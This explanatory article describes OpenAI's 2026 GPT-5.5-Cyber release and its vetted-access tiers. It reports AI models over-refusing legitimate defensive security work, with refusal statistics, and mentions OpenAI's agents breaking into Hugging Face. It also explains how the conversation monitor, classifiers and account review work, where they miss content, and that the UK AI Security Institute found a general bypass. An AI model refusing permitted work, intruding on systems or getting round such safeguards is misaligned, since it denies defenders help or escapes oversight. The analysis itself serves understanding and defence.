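# GPT-5.5-Cyber: OpenAI's limited release of a security model to vetted defenders

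## What OpenAI released in May 2026, and why

GPT-5.5-Cyber is a variant of OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.5 for people who defend computer systems against attack. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI opened a limited preview of it to defenders of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid and the water supply. OpenAI had trained the model mainly to carry out security requests that GPT-5.5 declined, and did not intend the preview to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. In its announcement, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI recommended that most defenders instead use GPT-5.5 through Trusted Access for Cyber (Trusted Access for short), a programme that loosens security restrictions for users whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked.

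Much of what was true of the May 2026 preview is no longer true of what OpenAI offers. The preview lasted about six weeks, until OpenAI replaced it with a full version on 22 June. Two successors have followed. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber was still available alongside it that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. GPT-6 Cyber reached its first customers on 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy for grading dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical, the top of the scale, according to International Business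 Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

On 30 April, a week before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would start rolling out GPT-5.5-Cyber, "a frontier cybersecurity model", within days. The message, which Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026) reproduces in full, also promised work with the industry and the government to "figure out trusted access for cyber", although OpenAI's programme for this had been running since February. Calling the model "frontier" is defensible because GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models of that spring, but anyone who read only Altman's message would have expected a jump in skill that the preview did not bring. In another message, which appears in Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*, Altman said the aim was to help companies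 secure themselves, starting soon.

### Why a defender needs the attacker's tool

An ordinary repair job shows why someone would build a model that refuses less. Suppose a company runs an online shop built with React, a popular free library for making web pages. In December 2025, React's developers announced a critical vulnerability, a flaw that somebody can use to break a program's security, in a part of the library called React Server Components. It allowed remote code execution, meaning a stranger could run commands of their choosing on the shop's server. The developers published a corrected version, and an engineer at the company installs it.

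To check whether the shop is now safe, the engineer can try the attack on a test copy, once without the fix and once with it. This is a better check than looking up the version number, which only shows that the new files arrived. An old copy may still be running on a forgotten server. The test requires an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of the vulnerability. A minimal exploit is enough, such as one that only reads a harmless file from the server. Security people call this a proof of concept. If it succeeds without the fix and fails with it, the patch works, at least against that form of the attack.

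The company might also hire a team to attack the whole shop and look for other ways in, which is called penetration testing. Or the engineer might find that somebody got in before the patch and left a program behind. Taking that program apart to learn what it does is called malware analysis.

An engineer who asks a language model for help with any of this will type much the same words as a criminal would. What separates the two people is who owns the server and whether the owner has agreed, and neither fact is in the request. (The engineer can add a line claiming to own the server. So can the criminal.)

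OpenAI's announcement included an example request for a proof of concept of the React flaw, with documentation, to confirm that a fix had worked. Default GPT-5.5 either returned a notice of "possible cybersecurity risk" instead of an answer, or declined to write the exploit and offered safer substitutes, including rules for searching a server's logs and a tool that looks for outdated versions. Both count as refusals, which can come from the model's training or from a separate filter that blocks the answer. OpenAI showed that with Trusted Access, the same request produced a small vulnerable server, a working exploit and notes on how to fix the problem.

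None of the substitutes shows whether the attack still works, which is what the engineer wanted to know. They are still useful, and a version check would probably catch most unpatched servers.

OpenAI had described the problem three months earlier, when it started Trusted Access. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it gave the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step of a repair or of a break-in, and conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered honest work. A filter that examines only the request can't stop the criminal without also stopping the engineer. OpenAI's solution was to use information beyond the request. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it argued that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, and that it should therefore widen access based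 on evidence about who the user is.

### How much honest work the filters stopped

The most careful count of these refusals, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), covers models older than GPT-5.5. It examined 2,390 requests that student teams had typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which students protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them overall, 34.3 per cent of those about malware analysis, and 43.8 per cent of those about hardening a system, which means closing off the openings an attacker might use.

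The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 per cent of the rest. These figures imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, so most refusals must have been of requests without one, and a list of forbidden words doesn't explain them. Campbell and colleagues reached a similar view by training classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier given only the trigger words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to recognise a range of topics close to harm, and defenders work on those topics all day.

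The most important result for OpenAI's design is that the models refused more requests from students who said they were defenders or that the contest was authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of those requests, against 11.6 per cent from students who made no such claim. When the researchers reworded the same requests to leave the claim out, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them, which would be reasonable, since attackers do lie about being researchers. If they are right, defenders cannot solve the problem by explaining themselves and need another way to prove authorisation to the system, such as a verified account.

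The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and counted evasive or watered-down answers as refusals along with flat denials. The 12.2 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5.5 refuses.

Defenders had the same complaint about later models. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for many defenders across the leading models. A month earlier, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had run into the problem after intruders, which turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, broke into its systems. Its staff wanted to use a language model to analyze the record of the attack, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The commercial providers' filters blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security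 incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead did the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face named no provider and said that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

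### From the February pilot to the full version

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 5 February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access as a pilot |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 14 April | OpenAI widens Trusted Access and offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to paying customers |
| 7 May | OpenAI opens the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview |
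| 22 June | OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber |

OpenAI launched the pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work, and set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. It argued that defenders should get the best tools first because many models with similar abilities, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available. Security teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group, and GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber grew out of that arrangement.

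Then Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, took the more drastic step of not releasing a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners use Mythos for defence through a consortium called Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations also received access. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way.

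A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber and said it was extending Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The model refused less and had a new ability to examine compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs, without the human-written source code. This matters for malware analysis because malware almost never comes with its source code.

Help Net Security called GPT-5.5 itself OpenAI's answer to Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI gave a different account in April, writing that it was preparing for stronger models of its own in the coming months. The February pilot is good evidence that OpenAI had the general plan before Anthropic announced Mythos. Competition may have had more influence on how quickly OpenAI moved in April and May, though the published record doesn't settle this.

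The release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April made the engineer's problem worse before the preview eased it. Because the model was more skilled at security tasks than GPT-5.4, OpenAI put stricter filters around it and warned that "some users may find [them] annoying initially". Honest defenders got a more useful model but faced more obstacles to using it unless they had joined Trusted Access. Trusted Access was enough for reviewing code or checking a patch on a test machine, but users could still get refusals when they wanted to attack a running system with its owner's permission. OpenAI meant the preview, the most permissive of three access levels, for these users.

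This also helps to explain why OpenAI released a more permissive model first and a more capable one later. The company presented the preview as one stage of a gradual rollout. It would pair the looser behaviour with stronger identity checks and monitoring for misuse, and learn from a small group of partners. Because capability stayed roughly constant, the likely cause of any problem would be the permissiveness or the checks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) called the May release "an initial permissive-only preview". By 22 June the company was ready with a new version, which it described as more capable as well as more permissive.

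Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, whereas OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to anyone with a paid account and let only vetted defenders use it for risky work. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* treated OpenAI's approach as the more open of the two, while the White House was discussing whether the government should have a role in such releases. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced its own tiered scheme, with three levels of access for security professionals, and said that the members of Project Glasswing would move into one of them.

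## Who could use which model, and how they were checked

In May 2026, the engineer from the online shop could have met GPT-5.5 at any of three access levels. The level belonged to the account, so OpenAI had settled much of what the model would do before the engineer typed anything. OpenAI described the levels in its announcement of 7 May:

| Access level | What changes | Intended work | Who qualified |
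| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | General use, software development, office work | Any paying customer |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Filters block less defensive work | Code review, ranking vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, checking patches | Individuals and organisations that OpenAI had verified and approved |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive behaviour, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised red teaming and penetration testing, controlled tests of exploits | At first, defenders of critical infrastructure, with separate approval |

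In May, OpenAI said that defenders needed more than the middle level only if their authorised work still ran into refusals. A later OpenAI help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, changed the condition to work that requires offensive capabilities. A malware analyst whose legitimate requests were repeatedly refused had a case for GPT-5.5-Cyber under the May wording, but probably doesn't under the later one. Meeting the condition didn't guarantee access. A penetration tester who worked only for web shops would have fitted the intended work in the last row, but the preview was for defenders of critical infrastructure.

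### What stayed blocked after approval

OpenAI said its safeguards would still block malicious activity by approved users. Its examples were credential theft (stealing passwords or login keys), stealth (hiding from security tools), persistence (keeping a way back into a machine after a break-in), malware deployment, and exploitation of third-party systems.

The list is hard to apply to red teaming, which is an authorised imitation of a whole adversary campaign. Real adversaries steal passwords, hide, and leave themselves a way back in, and a red team that did none of this would test very little. OpenAI named red teaming as a use for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and its help page includes research into evading detection among the work that Trusted Access may support.

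OpenAI's contract for organisations resolves the conflict on paper. It prohibits many techniques, including evasion and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the same network), but exempts authorised security testing that doesn't enable real harm or target live systems without permission. Whether a use is allowed therefore depends more on permission than on technique. OpenAI has not said which of the five blocked activities an approved red team could get GPT-5.5-Cyber to imitate.

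### How an individual got in

Individuals applied and proved their identity through a page on ChatGPT's website. When OpenAI widened the programme in April, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the check used a photo of a government-issued ID, processed by Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, which covers the stricter rules of the following autumn, also describes know-your-customer checks, like those banks run on new clients, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

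Applicants who passed Persona's check still needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". In April, it had promised clear, objective criteria, and more automation over time, so that it would not be deciding arbitrarily who gets access for legitimate work. An ID check fits that promise well, but somebody has to judge an applicant's ability to strengthen the ecosystem, and that factor seems to favour a security vendor with thousands of customers over an engineer who looks after one shop. OpenAI has not published how much each factor counts.

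An approved engineer could use GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks. GPT-5.5-Cyber could require further approval and additional controls, and OpenAI warned that no contract or purchase would guarantee access to it. At either level, the engineer could work only on systems they owned, operated, or had explicit permission to test.

### How an organisation got in

The shop could also apply as a company. On OpenAI's form, an organisation identifies itself, names a contact, states its relationship with OpenAI and explains what it wants access for. The person who submits the form then goes through a government ID check and gives basic facts about the business. OpenAI may ask for more details, such as information about the company's security skills and the workspace (the company's shared area on OpenAI's service) it plans to use.

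So one employee shows an ID, and the organisation answers for everyone else. The contract sets out what that means:

- The organisation warrants that its answers are true and must report any material change. A false answer is a breach of contract.
- Access runs only through credentials that OpenAI has approved: the organisation's ID, particular user accounts, and API keys, which are the codes that let a company's own programs use the model.
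- The organisation is responsible for everything that happens through those credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately.
- If someone outside the company suffers harm from use that broke the terms and makes a claim against OpenAI, the organisation pays. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply, although government bodies that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt from it.

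These terms give a large company good reason to watch its own staff. They would do little to deter a shell company that criminals had set up to get access, because it has no assets to lose. OpenAI's review is nearly the only safeguard against such an applicant.

OpenAI also told approved organisations to reserve a workspace for internal security work. They could not resell the access, build it into a product or pass it on to customers. These limits were awkward for security companies, whose business is protecting other people's systems. On 22 June, OpenAI made an exception that lets selected partners use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access inside the products and services they sell, as long as only the partners have direct access to the model.

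Some business customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests or the model's answers. Trusted Access did not include this arrangement, and OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the use of permissive models under it. OpenAI was especially wary of customers who reached its models through another company's platform, where it might know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

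### Keeping the account in the right hands

A verified account is worth stealing because whoever logs in to it gets the owner's access level without having to verify their identity with Persona. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that researchers had found allegedly stolen credentials for 20 million ChatGPT accounts circulating online.

Phishing is a common way to steal a login. The attacker sends a link to a copy of the login page, where the victim types in a password and perhaps a six-digit code from a phone. The attacker enters both on the real site a few seconds later, so the code doesn't prevent the theft.

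A passkey prevents this. It consists of two matching cryptographic keys, a public one that the website stores and a private one that stays with the user. At each login, the website sends a new random challenge, the user's device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The browser will use the passkey only at the web address it belongs to, so it doesn't work on the attacker's copy of the page even if the victim is fooled, and the victim has no password to give away.

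OpenAI based its rule for defenders on this technology. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, offered all ChatGPT users a setting that requires passkeys or physical security keys and turns off passwords. The setting also turns off account recovery by email or text message, since an attacker who had taken over the user's mailbox could otherwise get in that way. Login sessions are shorter, and users receive an alert at each login. OpenAI's support staff cannot help users recover their accounts, so anyone who loses every key may lose the account permanently.

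From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required this setting of individual Trusted Access members who used its "most cyber capable and permissive models". Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on, the one login that employees use for all of a company's services, included phishing-resistant authentication. OpenAI enforces the rule for individuals through its own login page. A company with a competent security team may well have better login protection than most individuals, but OpenAI relies on the company's statement and has not described any test of whether it is true.

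The June wording didn't make clear whether the rule covered every individual in the programme or only those with the most permissive models. In August, OpenAI announced that all individual accounts would need hardware security keys from 1 September, though existing users had until 1 October, according to its current troubleshooting page. The requirement also became stricter. In June, a passkey on a phone or in a password manager was enough. Now at least one passkey must be stored on a physical key from which it can't be copied, so a thief can't get it by breaking into the cloud account where a password manager keeps its copies.

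These measures don't stop a defender from lending the key to a friend. They also don't stop malicious software on the defender's laptop from using a session that is already open, although shorter sessions leave less time for that.

### Permission to attack a given target

The ID check and hardware-key login give OpenAI good evidence of who the engineer is and that the account is still in that person's hands. The engineer could still point the model at a competitor's shop, because neither control establishes whether a user may test a particular target.

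To keep users from attacking systems without permission, OpenAI relied mainly on promises. Applicants described their intended use and agreed to test only systems they owned or had permission to test. Filters and account monitoring might detect abuse as it happened, but OpenAI has described no step at which users had to prove they were allowed to test a particular server. In one of its published examples, a user asks for an attack on a live target and supplies only a domain name.

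Some proof of this kind is technically easy. Website owners routinely show that they control a domain by placing a code on the site, and OpenAI could demand the same before GPT-5.5-Cyber attacked a web address. This would help the engineer, who runs the shop's server, but it would suit a hired penetration tester less well. The tester's permission is in a contract with the client, which may cover only certain machines on certain dates, and many machines inside a company's network have no public address where a code could be placed.

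OpenAI acknowledged the gap on the day it released the preview, writing that expanding access responsibly requires stronger confidence in who is using the model, "what systems they are targeting ...". It mentioned "approved-use scoping" among the preview's controls, which presumably means limits on what each customer could use the model for. It didn't say whether those limits named particular systems. On 22 June it announced plans to work with enterprise customers and partners to supply its safeguards with identifiers for the systems those organizations operate or protect. A filter could then treat an attack on a customer's own server differently from the same attack on someone else's.

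OpenAI's identity checks also have limits. An ID card establishes a person's name, but it doesn't rule out a criminal without a record or an employee with a grudge. The checks are still useful, because an attacker who has shown a passport has more to fear from an investigation than one with a throwaway account. OpenAI concedes on its application form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

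### Numbers, rejections and lost access

OpenAI has not given a more precise public count of members since April, when it spoke of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In November, according to The Vanguard USA, it said that "thousands" of security professionals were taking part in Daybreak, the suite of security products that now includes Trusted Access. These figures are too vague to show how much membership has grown. By 22 June, OpenAI also had Trusted Access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union.

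OpenAI has not published how many people or organisations received the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview. It also has not disclosed how many applications it received, what share it rejected or how many users it removed for misuse. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting was strict.

A few grounds for rejection are public. OpenAI turns down individuals under 18, does not offer the programme in every region, and may reject an application that is inaccurate or incomplete. An applicant rejected for another reason may never learn why, because support staff cannot give details of the checks. They cannot override the decision either. Some secrecy makes sense, since a list of the signals OpenAI looks for would help impostors fake them, but it also means that an honest applicant doesn't know what to correct.

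Several people on OpenAI's community forum have reported passing Persona's ID check but still failing verification. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a user who was then told that either their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account was ineligible, which are different problems. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes another user, who had been in the programme since mid-April. Their work email address did not qualify for Advanced Account Security, so OpenAI's support staff suggested using a personal one. The user opened a new account, passed Persona's check again, and got the same message. In that case, a rule meant to protect vetted defenders seems to have kept one of them from staying in the programme. People who got in without trouble have little reason to post, so the forum can't show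 how common such cases are.

OpenAI has confirmed that it found a technical issue in its verification process. It removed access from the individual accounts affected and apologised. The account holders had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in people it should have rejected.

Users could lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse. Individuals can lose approval if they switch off Advanced Account Security. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reported losing access on 7 July 2026 only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. The notice said to contact support about any error, but support replied that it could not override the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, lists responses to suspected misuse, from extra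 monitoring to a ban. OpenAI's contract with organisations allows it to suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Its public instructions explain how to fix a problem and reapply, but they don't mention any appeal to an independent reviewer.

### How the levels changed after the preview

On 10 August, OpenAI replaced the upper two levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue corresponds roughly to GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access and gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards. Red is for specialised security models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that Red requires a separate approval and that most companies should start with Blue. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, in effect added a further level, because even organisations in Red need specific approval for it and must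 send their requests from internet addresses on an approved list. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small initial group of customers to concern that the model could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should make it less likely to stray onto other people's systems by accident, but it doesn't establish that the researcher had the right to set that scope. OpenAI will remove the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview model from its API on 1 February 2027.

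## How requests were blocked or allowed

When the engineer asked for an exploit to test the React fix, GPT-5.5 could decline the request, or a separate filter could block the answer. OpenAI could also act later against the whole account if its requests began to look suspicious. The GPT-5.5 system card describes these measures. It covers the ordinary model and Trusted Access but doesn't mention GPT-5.5-Cyber.

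### Refusals trained into the model

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised, destructive or harmful actions, such as deploying malware, stealing credentials or copying data out of somebody else's network. It also adjusted the training to reduce unnecessary refusals and answers full of warnings. "Clearly" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, because requests like the engineer's are more ambiguous than one for ransomware to use on a hospital.

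OpenAI tested these refusals on requests it had kept out of the training data, measuring how often the model's responses followed its policy. On requests from real users, with identifying details removed, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 followed the policy 92.8 per cent of the time, down from 96.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. On synthetic requests covering situations that rarely come up in real use, it did so 97.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.4.

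OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower. Still, the failure rate on the real requests doubled, from 3.6 to 7.2 per cent, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The score also doesn't show whether the failures were refusals of legitimate work or help with attacks, since the test mixed legitimate and forbidden requests and presumably counted both kinds of mistake.

### The filter around the model

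The filter, which OpenAI calls a conversation monitor, checks both requests and answers during the conversation. One of its two parts is a fast classifier that detects whether the text is about cybersecurity. It sorts by topic, so a student's question about how websites store passwords should get the same result as a request for ransomware.

Anything the classifier flags goes to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released to sort content according to a written policy. This "safety reasoner" decides where the answer fits in a taxonomy of cyber threats, if anywhere, and blocks answers that count as high risk.

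OpenAI doesn't say why it splits the work, but cost is the likely reason. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with security, and running a reasoning model over all of them would be slow and expensive. The drawback is that security content the classifier misses never reaches the reasoner.

The classifier would easily recognize the engineer's request as related to cybersecurity, since it named a published vulnerability and asked for an exploit. The reasoner would then place the answer in the taxonomy, where code for running commands on a server belongs in the same category regardless of who asked for it. If the filter blocked the answer, the engineer saw the notice of possible cybersecurity risk and an invitation to apply for Trusted Access.

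OpenAI published no accuracy figure for this filter in the GPT-5.5 card. The closest figure is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. On deliberately difficult examples, the newer filter caught 80.6 per cent of the high-risk cybersecurity cases, compared with 94.8 per cent in biology. OpenAI found that the reasoner performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. But the newer filter also included classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer, so the 80.6 per cent figure can't be applied to GPT-5.5. The card also doesn't report how often the filter blocked legitimate requests.

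### Work that ordinary users could not get

OpenAI also used the filter to hold back some dual-use work (work useful for both defence and attack) from everyone outside Trusted Access. It named two examples:

- **Scaled agentic vulnerability research** means setting a model to search for unknown flaws largely on its own, for hours or days, often along many lines at once.
- **Chained exploit development** means combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. A flaw in a web browser, for instance, may let an attacker run code only inside a sealed-off area of the computer. The attacker needs another flaw to get out.

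OpenAI focused on these because its capability tests suggested that GPT-5.5 might help attackers most with them. It acknowledged that they could also help defenders considerably. For example, a browser maker would want to learn of such a chain before anyone else did.

The July card shows more clearly what OpenAI allowed and restricted, at least by then. OpenAI allowed all users to get help with security education, debugging and "human-led identification of vulnerabilities in code", but restricted long-running research by agents. So a developer could ask GPT-5.6 to look for mistakes in a file, but not to keep searching an operating system until it found a way in. The distinction depends partly on how much of the work a person directs, which is hard to measure because programmers routinely leave coding agents running for hours.

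The engineer asked for an exploit for a single published flaw, which required neither working at scale nor chaining flaws together. Default GPT-5.5 still refused, so its restrictions on ordinary users went beyond those two kinds of work.

### Review of the whole account

A series of requests gives more evidence of intent than a single one. Suppose the engineer and a criminal make identical requests for an exploit, and both get it. The engineer then asks for help installing the patch on the shop's other servers, while the criminal asks how to run the exploit against a list of strangers' addresses.

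Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. OpenAI considers both the potential for misuse and the user's apparent intent. It may act even against dual-use work if it sees signs of malice or a pattern of escalation. Depending on the case, it can:

- monitor the account more closely
- apply stricter blocking to it
- prompt the user to apply for Trusted Access
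- take away the most advanced cyber capabilities
- suspend or ban the account.

Prompting a user to apply is hardly a penalty, and it makes sense when an account looks dangerous but might belong to a defender, because OpenAI can then check who the person is.

Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models complicate the review because thousands of people may be using one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so it can act against one person who misuses the product instead of cutting off the whole business. For customers with a lot of security work, OpenAI also has arrangements for preserving content that the classifiers flag as a severe risk, so that it can investigate, or for sharing threat intelligence.

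OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag valuable defensive work. It gives this as a reason for expanding Trusted Access.

Account review also fits OpenAI's view of how a serious attack would unfold. In July, OpenAI argued that meaningful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so it worries less about one bad answer than about a way around its safeguards that keeps working. The argument is plausible for a long campaign against a bank, but less reassuring about someone who needs a single working exploit for a well-known flaw, though that person may well find one online without GPT-5.5.

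### What Trusted Access loosened

Trusted Access mainly loosened the classifiers that block requests. In its May announcement, OpenAI promised approved defenders "lower classifier-based refusals" while continuing to block malicious activity. Account monitoring also continued. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's trusted-access programmes "do not remove monitoring or permit the highest-risk categories of assistance".

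Many of the model's trained refusals also remained. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user with Trusted Access asked GPT-5.5 to try the React exploit on a live website. The model declined and offered a safer check, limited to systems the user's organisation owned. This refusal probably came from training, since the reply was an ordinary answer from the model rather than a notice from the filter. GPT-5.5-Cyber instead wrote the code for a live attack and tried it on a local test server.

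Default GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote a refusal when asked for the React exploit, but with Trusted Access it wrote one. If Trusted Access had changed only the filter, some of those refusals should have persisted. OpenAI may also have given the model some sign that the user was verified, or the model's answers may have varied between attempts. The company hasn't explained the difference.

In August, OpenAI ran a test that separates the two kinds of refusal more clearly. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model at the time, requests for advanced work such as developing exploit chains and bypassing authentication. The model completed 1.5 per cent of them with the filter on and 2.0 per cent with the filter removed for vetted users. Removing the filter barely helped with requests like these, so OpenAI needed a model with different training. The filter probably matters more for everyday defensive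 work, which this test didn't cover.

### Blocked defenders and served attackers

Any such filter will sometimes block a defender, as commercial providers' filters did when Hugging Face's staff were investigating a break-in, and sometimes let an attacker's request through. A blocked defender usually loses time or has to use a weaker tool, although delay during a break-in can be very harmful. An attacker with a working exploit can do far more damage, but there are far fewer attackers than defenders.

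The filter can be thought of as giving each answer a risk score and blocking everything above a threshold. OpenAI describes categories instead of a score, but blocking another category has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more defenders. To stop more attackers while blocking fewer defenders, OpenAI needs a filter that is better at telling them apart, or more information about the user.

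OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could also hinder harmless users, and it let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Vetting helps because it changes the mix of people sending requests. As an invented example, suppose the public and a group of vetted users each send 100,000 security requests. Attackers send one in 100 of the public's requests but only one in 10,000 of the vetted group's. A strict filter blocks 90 per cent of attackers' requests and 20 per cent of defenders' requests. A loose filter blocks 60 per cent of attackers' requests and 2 per cent of defenders'.

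| Invented example | Attackers' requests answered | Defenders' requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General public, strict filter | 100 | 19,800 |
| General public, loose filter | 400 | 1,980 |
| Vetted users, strict filter | 1 | 19,998 |
| Vetted users, loose filter | 4 | about 2,000 |

Among the general public, the strict filter stops 300 more attack requests than the loose one but blocks 17,820 more defensive requests, or about 59 for each attack request stopped. Among vetted users, it stops only three more attack requests and blocks about 6,000 more defensive requests for each. The filters work equally well in both groups, and only the share of attackers differs. If answering one attack request does as much harm as blocking 100 defensive requests, OpenAI should use the strict filter for the public and the loose one for vetted users.

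The example also shows why defenders can complain so much about a filter that works as intended. Under the strict setting, defenders send about 96 per cent of the public's blocked requests, even though the filter is far more likely to block an attacker's request than a defender's.

The example overstates the case for vetting in one respect. Attackers who get past an identity check or steal a verified account are probably more skilled and determined than the average attacker, so each answer they get may do more harm. This is a good reason to keep some safeguards on vetted accounts. But with these numbers, the loose filter is still the better of the two for vetted users unless answering one attacker does more than about 6,000 times as much harm as blocking one defensive request.

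Daybreak Blue succeeded the middle access level in August. Alex Goller of Illumio, a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that it closed the gap that had left Hugging Face's responders without frontier models. But a company that applies only after it discovers a break-in will still have to wait for approval.

### Advice and testing from outside

To help decide which requests GPT-5.5 should block, OpenAI asked its Cyber Frontier Risk Council where the safeguards might obstruct legitimate defence. OpenAI had announced a Frontier Risk Council in December 2025 to have experienced defenders work closely with its own teams, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

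The advisers recommended keeping many kinds of authorised vulnerability research available under two conditions. The work should stay on systems the user owns, on open-source software or in a lab, and the model should produce only things that serve defence, such as code for running tests, crash reproductions, patch checks, attack detection rules or fixes. They thought some more advanced work might be too sensitive for general release, but considered it important for verified defenders, owners of the systems concerned, computer emergency response teams and specialised security teams.

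A filter can examine the model's output much more easily than it can establish who owns a server. Even so, the engineer's request shows that the second condition is hard to apply, because the advisers wanted to protect patch checking, which requires a working exploit. OpenAI said the advice informed its safeguards and that it was still using the advice to refine the boundary. It didn't say which recommendations it had adopted.

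OpenAI also had outsiders test the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a general way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI responded with several updates, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because of a configuration issue in the version OpenAI supplied. OpenAI reports that in separate tests by outside experts, the final configuration blocked every serious evasion those experts had found and verified. These were known attacks, which are easier to block than new ones.

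### The missing account of GPT-5.5-Cyber's safeguards

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a system card for either version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The list of recent updates on its *Deployment safety* page includes a card for GPT-6 Cyber but none for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The May announcement listed stronger verification, misuse monitoring, approved-use scoping and account-level controls for the preview, but didn't explain how any of them worked or how the filter's settings differed from those for GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access. It also reported no tests of the safeguards.

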